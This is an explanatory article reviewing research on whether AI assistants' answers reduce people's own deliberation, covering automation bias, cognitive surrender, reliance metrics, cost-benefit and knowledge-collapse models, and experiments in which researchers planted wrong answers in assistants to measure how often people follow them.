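# Do AI answers crowd out people's own deliberation? The evidence and its meaning for AI oversight and preference learning

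## Deliberation, reliance and how each is measured

Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists are testing whether people think less for themselves when AI assistants such as ChatGPT can answer almost any question within seconds. Deliberation, in this research, is effortful reasoning in which a person weighs reasons or checks an answer before accepting it. An AI answer crowds out deliberation when its availability leads a person to deliberate less than they otherwise would. The question matters for schools and hospitals, and for AI development, because developers depend on human judgment to supervise and train their systems.

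Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her landlord may keep her deposit over a scuffed floor. The assistant replies that ordinary wear does not count as damage, and she uses that answer in a letter to the landlord. The AI crowded out her thinking if she would otherwise have spent an hour reading the tenancy rules. If she would have asked a neighbour, guessed, or let the matter drop, she lost no deliberation, and she may have gained some if the reply prompted her to look up the rule. We can't tell which of these happened just from seeing that she accepted the answer.

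Accepting the AI's answer may also have been sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, treat this as a central obstacle to studying reliance on AI, because when the advice is good, a drop in independent judgment may just be an efficient division of labour. To get around this, they asked about tiny visual details in films, which their model almost always got wrong, and compared people who could consult the model with people who could not.

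In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, participants wrote prescriptions with or without software that issues safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. If the researchers had observed only people using the software, they could not have known how many of the errors made with incorrect alerts would have happened anyway.

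### Intuition, reflection and the bat-and-ball problem

Psychologists usually place deliberation within dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic intuition ("System 1") and slow, effortful reflection ("System 2"). In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) illustrates System 1 with recognising a teacher's face and System 2 with finding the square root of 19,163 by hand. His Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three problems on which the two kinds of thinking give different answers. The best known asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

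The arithmetic is easy once explained, and the main difficulty is doubting the first answer that comes to mind. Frederick found "10 cents" crossed out beside the correct answer, "5 cents", on people's papers, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%. Of the 3,428 people who took the test, most of them students, 33% solved none of the three problems and 17% solved all of them.

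A low score might reflect weak arithmetic instead of a failure to stop and think. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, reply that the test predicts people's beliefs, preferences and judgments better than ordinary maths tests do, and that questions without any maths can measure the same trait. One such question, which *Tell Us What You Really Think* uses as its opening example, asks what place a runner holds after passing the person in second. (Second, though "first" comes to mind.)

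Researchers usually take a correct answer on the Cognitive Reflection Test as a sign that the person reflected, and the tempting wrong answer as a sign that they did not. This inference fails when people can use an AI assistant, because someone who types "5 cents", the correct answer to the bat-and-ball question, may have copied it. Studies that give the test to people with an AI therefore need a measure of reflection other than the score.

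### Offloading, automation bias and surrender

People offloaded mental work long before chatbots existed. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading can free attention for harder parts of a problem. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 studies, concludes that offloading becomes harmful when learners stop verifying, stop reflecting or give up ownership of the task. It adds that heavy use of AI is not in itself overreliance.

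Overreliance means following wrong AI advice when one would have done better without it. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong answer. Both terms describe the outcome, not how hard the person thought. Someone can overrely even after long and careful thought if a wrong answer comes with a persuasive argument.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Shutting down that engine was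 an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong prompt. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alarm.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The weak form fits the idea of crowded-out deliberation well, but the strong form fits less well because the person may have weighed the evidence and then trusted the machine too much. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available. A person who accepts a wrong answer about an obscure film, with nothing else to consult, has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias in this sense. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the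 term more loosely for any tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations.

Cognitive surrender, the newest of these terms, means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026) coined it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* as part of their Tri-System Theory, which adds AI to intuition and deliberation as a third system of thought. They tested for it by giving people an assistant that was secretly wrong on some questions. Surrender differs from offloading because the person hands over the reasoning itself. A student who works out which equation a problem calls for and then multiplies with a calculator has only offloaded a step, but pasting in the whole problem and copying the reply would be surrender. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Surrender to an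 AI that happens to be right produces no overreliance, so a researcher who counts only mistakes will miss it.

### Less thinking now, weaker ability later, worse-founded beliefs

Writers often treat three possible harms as one, though they can occur separately. One is that a person thinks less about the task. For a tedious task this may be no loss, since saving effort may be the purpose of the tool.

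A person can also become less able to do the task alone, even when every AI answer is correct, because they have skipped the practice that builds skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. The paper attributes the loss to surrender because calculators and search engines, which left the reasoning to the student, had caused no similar decline. That explanation is plausible, but a fall in what students retain is only indirect evidence of how they worked.

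The remaining harm is worse-founded beliefs, which a person holds on weaker grounds or with more confidence than those grounds support. The tenant may now be certain about a rule that she could not explain or defend, and that may not apply where she lives. Some researchers use the term "belief offloading" for letting an AI settle what one thinks. This harm can occur without any loss of effort, because a person can spend an hour discussing a question with an assistant and come away more confident in a wrong answer.

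### What researchers record

No instrument in this field measures deliberation directly. Researchers infer it from things they can count, and each of these leaves some uncertainty about whether or how much people deliberated.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted accuracy | Share of correct answers with the AI at hand | Whether the person or the AI did the work |
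| Override rate | Share of cases in which a person who has seen the AI's answer gives a different one | Whether the person was right to differ |
| Time and effort | Time spent, sources opened, length of written reasons | Whether a fast answer was careless or efficient |
| Judgment suspension | How often people decline to answer or say "I don't know" | Whether they knew more than they thought |
| Confidence and calibration | How sure people are, and how closely this matches how often they are right | Where the confidence came from |
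| Persistence | How long people keep trying before giving up | Whether they lack the will or expect effort not to pay |
| Unaided performance | How well people do once the AI has gone | How much they deliberated while they had it |
| Self-report | People's own accounts of their effort, trust or reliance | Whether the accounts match what they did |

In practice, researchers mostly measure accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only about five measured the effect of advice by comparing accuracy with and without it.

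Self-report is easy to collect, and many studies include it, but it predicts behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was .425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

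Judgment suspension and calibration show whether people notice the limits of what they know, which accuracy does not. In one of the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, with no money at stake, the rate of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it, while average confidence rose from about 30 to about 76.

That experiment also shows how one measure can distort another. People without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time in the two earlier studies, but 17% of the time in this one, which asked for a confidence rating after every response. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing. They dropped it from the next study, and the rate rose to 32%.

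### Two reliance ratios

Accuracy with an AI mixes two skills: taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate them by having people answer each question twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's answer. They then compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person ends up right.
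- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person ends up right.

The invented figures below show why both are necessary. Two groups each work through the same 100 cases. Each group gets 60 right without the AI, and the AI gets 70 right.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Group A right at the end | Group B right at the end |
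|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **All cases** | | **100** | **70** | **70** |

Both groups finish with 70 correct answers. Group A, which overrelies on the AI, switched to the AI's correct answer in 24 of 30 cases (80%) but kept its own answer when the AI was wrong in only 6 of 20 (30%). Group B, which underrelies, switched in 12 of 30 cases (40%) and kept its own answer in 18 of 20 (90%). A group that accepted every AI answer would also score 70, with ratios of 100% and 0%.

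The override rate is also inconclusive, because it counts correct and mistaken departures from the AI's answer alike. Half of the departures in each group are mistakes, even though Group B looks more independent because it departs in 36 cases and Group A in 12.

The difference starts to matter when the AI gets worse. Suppose it is now right in only 50 cases, while the groups still get 60 right alone and keep their ratios. If the person is first wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and the person is first right and the AI wrong in 30, Group A ends with 55 correct answers, fewer than the 60 it gets alone, and Group B ends with 65.

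Some groups are more prone to ignoring good AI advice, and others to following bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, using reviews the AI misjudged half the time. Among people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, those who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict in 29.59% of cases, while those who were initially right kept their answer against the AI's wrong verdict in 71.87%. They therefore erred mainly by ignoring good advice. When highlighted words accompanied the verdict as an explanation, the first ratio rose to 38.87% and the second barely changed. An improvement in one ratio can also come with a decline in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples followed more of the good advice but also more of the bad.

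The ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, also counts accepting the AI's answer in those cases as overreliance. By that method, Group A overrelies in 24 of the AI's 30 errors, while Schemmer and colleagues would count 14 of 20. The narrower count is better for a claim about crowding out, because in the ten extra cases the person had already answered wrongly without the AI. Neither count distinguishes people who kept their own answer out of stubbornness from those who kept it after careful checking.

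Another difficulty is that neither ratio can be calculated without a first, unaided answer, and asking for that answer can change how much people rely on the advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists requiring an initial decision among the techniques that reduce overreliance, because it makes people engage with the problem before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of procedure. The tenant with the scuffed floor went to the assistant first, as people often do, so these experiments probably underestimate how readily someone like her would accept a wrong answer.

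## Why an available answer might reduce thinking

People who can see an AI's answer may think less because thinking no longer seems worth the effort, because the answer makes them feel they already know, or because fast answers have made slow work feel harder. These explanations lead to different predictions about when people will stop checking and whether they will start again once the AI is no longer available.

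### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People weigh the effort of doing the task or verifying the AI's answer against what they would gain from it. Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simple formula expresses the same idea. A person checks the answer only if

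V × (q_d − q_a) > c

where V is the value of being right, q_a is the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is right, q_d is the chance of being right after checking, and c is the cost of the effort.

Suppose being right is worth $10 and checking takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If the AI is right 95% of the time and checking would raise that to 97%, the check is worth $0.20 and the person skips it. If the figures are 50% and 70%, the check is worth $2 and the person does it. Better AI therefore reduces checking even among people who are neither lazy nor careless. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. If the tenant's deposit is $1,000, the same two-point gain is worth $20 and she should check.

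The formula also shows why an AI answer can crowd out thinking that would otherwise have happened. Without an AI, the alternative to thinking is usually a guess. If a guess is right 40% of the time and careful thought 70%, thinking adds $3 to the expected gain, so the person thinks. With the 95% AI, the person stops thinking and is better off. The expected gain is now $9.50, compared with $6.50 from thinking without the AI, after subtracting the cost of thinking.

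People who misjudge q_a can make the wrong choice about whether to check. Someone who believes the AI is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, will skip a check worth $2. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models how such beliefs form. People start from what they have heard about an assistant's reliability and update it with each answer they see confirmed or refuted. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives that figure the weight of ten observed answers. After 20 correct answers in a row, their estimate is (8 + 20) / 30, or 93%. A run of correct answers can therefore be enough to weaken the effect of a warning. The model has been tested only in Trattner's simulations.

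Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one of them. People accepted more wrong recommendations in medium mazes than in easy ones, where checking took less effort. Highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlighting did. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the AI's mistakes obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

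An AI can therefore increase checking if it makes checking easy enough. But the simulated AI was right about 80% of the time throughout, so these experiments support the part of the account about effort but don't test the prediction that people check less when the AI is better. The account can also explain almost any result after the fact, because a researcher can always suppose that the effort felt too great. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addressed this problem by measuring how much money different explanations were worth to people. As the account predicts, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or the maze was harder.

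### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave describe the routes by which people reach an answer. The examples below illustrate these routes with the bat-and-ball problem.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 answers | "Ten cents" comes to mind and the person writes it down |
| Deliberation | Doubt prompts System 2 to take over | The person checks the sum and gets five cents |
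| Cognitive offloading | The AI helps while the person keeps reasoning | The person sets up the equation, has the AI solve it and checks the result |
| Cognitive surrender | After a brief look, the person adopts the AI's answer | The person reads the problem, asks the AI and copies the reply |
| Autopilot | The person adopts the AI's answer without engaging with the problem | The person pastes in the problem unread and copies the reply |
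| Hybrid routes | The person goes back and forth | The person verifies the AI's answer and then adopts it |

Shaw and Nave could not observe whether people kept reasoning, so they used outcomes to distinguish surrender from offloading. When people consulted an AI that was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading. Surrender would therefore include people who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing, and offloading would include people who had already solved the problem and ignored the AI.

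Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes beyond automation bias because it is a general disposition to depend on the AI, not a particular kind of error. The concept is broader, but it does not require a third system. In *Before You Think* (2026), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues describe surrender as ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning. They predict that people would defer just as much, and become just as overconfident, if a confident human adviser gave the same answers. This is not a result, and they have a rival theory to defend, "System 0", in which AI shapes thinking before it starts by selecting what people see, as Google's AI-written search summaries do.

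Tri-System Theory works better as a classification than as an explanation. Shaw and Nave expect surrender when people are short of time, face a complex task, know little about the subject or trust the AI. The cost-benefit account predicts the same, because time pressure and complexity raise c, ignorance lowers q_d and trust raises q_a. Shaw and Nave go beyond that account only in proposing that a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative and so weakens the doubt that would normally lead a person to deliberate.

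### Feeling that one knows enough

That proposal concerns metacognition, people's monitoring of their own thinking. Before answering a question, people judge whether they know enough. If a correct answer earns ten cents, a wrong one costs ten cents and "I don't know" costs nothing, answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers how confident people need to be before they decide they know enough.

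On the cost-benefit account, a person considers checking the answer and decides it isn't worth the effort, whereas on the metacognitive account, the person may never consider checking because nothing feels wrong. The answer "ten cents" has this second effect in the bat-and-ball problem, and a smoothly worded AI answer might have it on almost any topic.

Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, and that advice normally lowers people's confidence when it conflicts with their own hunch. Their participants, however, followed wrong advice and became more confident. This is less surprising because many of them probably had no hunch about such obscure film details. But some must have had one, because the group with AI gave fewer correct answers than the group without it.

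These results do not show that the threshold moved. If the AI raises a person's confidence, the person will say "I don't know" less often even if the threshold stays the same. Marcoccia and colleagues add that people may simply trust the AI, or may find it easier to commit to an answer once one is on the screen. Their data cannot separate these possibilities.

### A new sense of how long a task should take

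Using AI may also make people less persistent after they lose access to it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took the AI away partway through a task. In two of three experiments, people then skipped significantly more problems than those who had never had it. The researchers suggest that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to good fortune and enjoy it less.

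The shift raises c, the felt cost of a check in the formula. If c rises from $0.50 to $2.50, a person will skip a check worth $2, even though neither the AI nor the problem has changed. The effect can also compound, since each use of the AI makes the next unaided attempt feel like more effort.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. They may then underestimate q_d and give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test either. People could also skip problems because they are irritated at losing a useful tool.

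### When unused skills fade

Over months or years, q_d itself may fall. The person who checks an AI that is right half the time does so because checking raises the chance of being right to 70%. If lack of practice cuts that figure to 54%, the check is worth only $0.40, and the person stops checking even though the AI has not improved. The person then gets even less practice, and q_d falls further.

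In Trattner's model of how this might happen, each genuine attempt to check an answer strengthens the person's memory of the rule involved, even if the attempt fails, as long as a correct explanation follows. Reading the explanation without trying first strengthens it much less, and the memory fades between uses. An assistant that is always right may therefore teach people less than one they know can be wrong, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. It defines collective overreliance as a shift from verifying to accepting. This is closer to surrender than to overreliance in the usual sense, because it includes accepting correct answers.

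The best-known long-run model concerns the knowledge that a society shares. In the economic model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. The main version makes four important assumptions:

- Knowing one's own situation is worth nothing without general knowledge.
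- Effort produces both kinds of knowledge, but people ignore the benefit to others when they decide how hard to work.
- The AI gives advice about a person's situation and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.

Better AI advice then helps each person today but reduces the effort that renews general knowledge. The size of the loss depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge without causing it to collapse. Above 4, a society can enter a cycle in which less knowledge makes effort less rewarding, people make less effort, and general knowledge eventually disappears. Once the AI is accurate enough, this collapse happens regardless of how much knowledge the society started with. Long-run welfare generally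 rises with the AI's accuracy at first and then falls.

The collapse depends on an elasticity above 4, which is a very strong response. The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also doubtful, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates knowledge, some knowledge survives a collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding an older generation would change its stability results. The model also cannot show how an individual's skills fade, because each person in it lives for only one period.

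### The case that little is lost

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. As Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, an outside resource counts as part of a person's thinking if it does what an internal process would do. On this view, someone who reasons with an AI is still thinking, and testing them without it is like testing Otto's memory without his notebook.

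This reply works better as an objection to the idea that only unaided performance matters than as a defence of accepting answers unchecked. Otto wrote his notes himself, whereas an assistant supplies conclusions that its user has never considered. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues list automatic endorsement, which looks much like surrender, among the conditions under which an AI becomes part of a person's mind. They accept that AI can extend the mind but warn that it also brings in its designers' objectives, which they call "cognitive colonization". A wrong answer about the deposit also costs the tenant money, regardless of where the thinking takes place.

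A more practical argument is that offloading frees effort for harder thinking. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as the view that AI complements human learning, so that people put their attention where it matters most. They cite a study in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them background on each problem. If this is right, a researcher who measures effort only on the task the AI took over will mistake a shift in effort for a loss. Liu and colleagues reply that people need some skills that seem easy to delegate in order to learn harder ones, as they need fractions to learn algebra. Offloading a skill is therefore safer for someone who has mastered it than for someone still learning it.

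### Findings that would tell the accounts apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and all of them are consistent with people checking less while the AI is present. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

| Account | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | People check less when they learn that the AI is accurate, and more when the stakes rise | People who know how accurate the AI is still skip checks that are clearly worth the effort |
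| Third system | People defer more to an AI than to an equally confident person giving the same answers | People defer equally to both |
| Metacognitive | More fluent wording reduces "I don't know" answers, with accuracy and effort unchanged | Wording makes no difference once people know how accurate the AI is |
| Reference point | The same task feels harder after using a fast AI than after using a slow one with the same answers | The AI's speed makes no difference |
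| Skill loss | Unaided performance falls over months, even among people who try hard | Performance recovers as soon as people have a reason to try |
| Freed effort | People spend the time they save on harder parts of the work | Total effort falls and the harder parts get no more attention |

Timing also helps to tell these explanations apart. A simple cost-benefit account implies that people will start thinking again as soon as the AI is gone, because their only alternative is again to guess. A shifted reference point would make them give up sooner, even after a short session with the AI, while an established skill should take much longer to fade.

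Trattner proposes a test of whether checking itself preserves skill. Suppose an assistant correctly judges that a trial in trained athletes cannot show whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise. People can simply copy that verdict, but if they are asked which change to the trial would alter it, they have to examine the evidence themselves. Trattner predicts that belief in the assistant's reliability will affect what people remember months later when they can copy, but not when they have to check. If that belief still matters when everyone checks, doubt must also help in some other way, perhaps by making people pay closer attention to the explanation that follows.

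## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

When an AI's answer is right, people who copy it and people who work the problem out give the same answer. Researchers can tell them apart by planting errors, because people who copy will give the planted answer, while people who reason may give the right one. A control group without AI shows how many people would have been right on their own.

Three teams ran experiments of this kind in 2026, using logic puzzles, film trivia and science questions. None told participants how often the AI would be wrong, and that choice heavily affects what the results mean.

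### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave gave people seven problems of the bat-and-ball type. A chat window running ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) appeared beside each problem, and people could use or ignore it. If someone asked about the problem on the screen, the assistant followed hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. It discussed anything else normally. The experiments included 1,372 people in all.

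In Study 1, 359 people came to a university laboratory. About a third had no AI, and they solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with AI opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8%. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without it, and people whose assistant was wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

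The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because the planted error was also the answer people tend to think of on their own. A person who thinks "ten cents", asks the assistant and reads "ten cents" counts as having followed it. People without AI got 54.2% of the problems wrong, presumably in many cases by giving the same wrong answer the assistant would have given.

A better measure is the 14.3-point gap between 45.8% and 31.5%, because chance alone decided who had the AI. This gap averages over all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat window had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on problems where people consulted the assistant when it was wrong, a net loss of roughly one correct answer for every four consultations.

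Those people would otherwise have reasoned their way to the answer, so this is fairly direct evidence of crowding out. It isn't conclusive, because the assistant justified its errors, and some people may have thought about the justification and found it convincing.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 people only 30 seconds per problem. Everyone worked on six problems with the assistant available and one without it as a baseline. On the baseline problem, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

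The time limit did not make people rely on the AI more, although Shaw and Nave's theory, which treats AI as a third system of thought, predicts that it would. People opened the chat on 49.9% of problems with the time limit and 53.9% without it, and they followed wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). The time limit mainly hurt people who rejected the AI's answer. When they overrode a wrong answer under time pressure, they found the right one less than a third of the time, compared with almost three-quarters across all the experiments. Part of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, since a missing answer counted as wrong.

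Study 3 tested whether people would resist bad answers if they had a reason to. Of its 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had been right. They overrode the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because pay and feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which helped.

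These override rates suggest that pay and feedback partly solved the problem, but a comparison with unaided work doesn't indicate that they reduced the accuracy lost to wrong AI answers. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy without AI, from 42.4% to 64.2%. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy to 30.7% in the group without pay and feedback and to 45.5% in the group with them, losses of 11.7 and 18.7 points. The baseline rests on a single problem per person, so the difference between the two losses could easily be chance.

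### How often the AI has to be right

The same results can be used to work out when access to the AI helps on balance. If the AI is right with probability p, average accuracy with it is

p × A_right + (1 − p) × A_wrong

where A_right and A_wrong are people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Setting this equal to A_none, their accuracy without AI, gives the break-even point:

p* = (A_none − A_wrong) / (A_right − A_wrong)

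In Study 1, an AI raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time, since (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36.

| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The assistant in Study 1 was right about half the time, so people who had it scored about 51% overall, five points more than people who did not. In the best-known demonstration of cognitive surrender, then, access to the AI made people more accurate on average. This is possible because most people get these problems wrong, so a wrong AI answer often replaces another wrong answer. People given pay and feedback were more accurate on their own, so the AI had to be right more often to help them, and an assistant that was right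 half the time did not improve their scores.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, which is probably false. People who learned that an assistant was excellent might copy all its answers. A_right would then be 100%, A_wrong would be zero, and the break-even point would equal their unaided accuracy, which was 45.8% in Study 1. People who learned that an assistant was poor might stop asking it, so its errors would do less harm.

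It also assumes that the AI's errors fall at random. If an AI tends to fail on questions that people would have got right, each error does more harm. The effect also varies between people, which an average doesn't show. Someone who can solve all seven problems alone can't improve with an assistant's help, but can do worse if it is wrong.

### Film trivia and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people in which the main outcome was whether people chose not to answer. Each person was asked six questions about films, such as what colour the turtle in *Momo* is, and could always decline to answer. Unlike "ten cents", the planted errors were answers that most people would not have come up with on their own.

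In Study 1a, people could ask a live model the question, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. From Study 1b onwards, they saw recordings of wrong answers that the model had given earlier. In some groups from Study 2 onwards, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. "Stakes" in the table refers to these payments. The table shows the share of questions on which people declined or were correct.

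| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

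In every comparison, access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. In Study 2, it also raised participants' confidence, even when there were stakes (from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100).

Stakes made people a little more careful. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment rule before every question, those with stakes consulted the AI on about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. Under the payment rule, people with AI would still have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

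Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered their predictions, recording publicly before they collected data that they expected stakes to make people decline more often and the AI to weaken that effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. Where stakes did make people decline more often, the increase was similar with and without AI. In Study 3, for example, it was nine points without AI and six with it. This counts against the idea that an AI answer makes people indifferent to the stakes. People with AI responded to them, but declined much less often to begin with.

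Study 4 displayed the AI's answer beside every question whether or not people wanted it, as search engines increasingly do. The results were nearly the same as when people had to ask for the answer, except that people without stakes were correct slightly less often (7% against 11%). AI answers can therefore displace "I don't know" even when people haven't asked for them.

The fall in correct answers is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached, but the scoring was lenient. "Green", "brown" and "blue" all counted as correct for the turtle, and "a car" was enough for a question about which vehicle a character drives. Some correct answers in the group without AI were therefore probably lucky guesses, and the fall probably reflects fewer such guesses as well as the loss of answers people knew.

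### Assistants that are wrong every time

People might copy an AI's wrong answer once and then learn from it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Depending on the assistant, the AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

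The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Told the right answers? | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One they had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
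| 3 | One they had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to rely less on the bad assistant. People who did not learn the right answers relied as much on an assistant that had been wrong four times as on one that had been right four times. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random, so differences between the groups of students cannot explain the result.

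Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each person was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. A perfect assistant and a useless one would therefore each agree with that person twice and disagree twice. Without feedback, people could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments.

People noticed some difference in quality. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right assistant persuaded people in 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong one in 53%. People also said afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors. They rejected some of the always-wrong assistant's claims, yet they were no warier of it in the last conversation.

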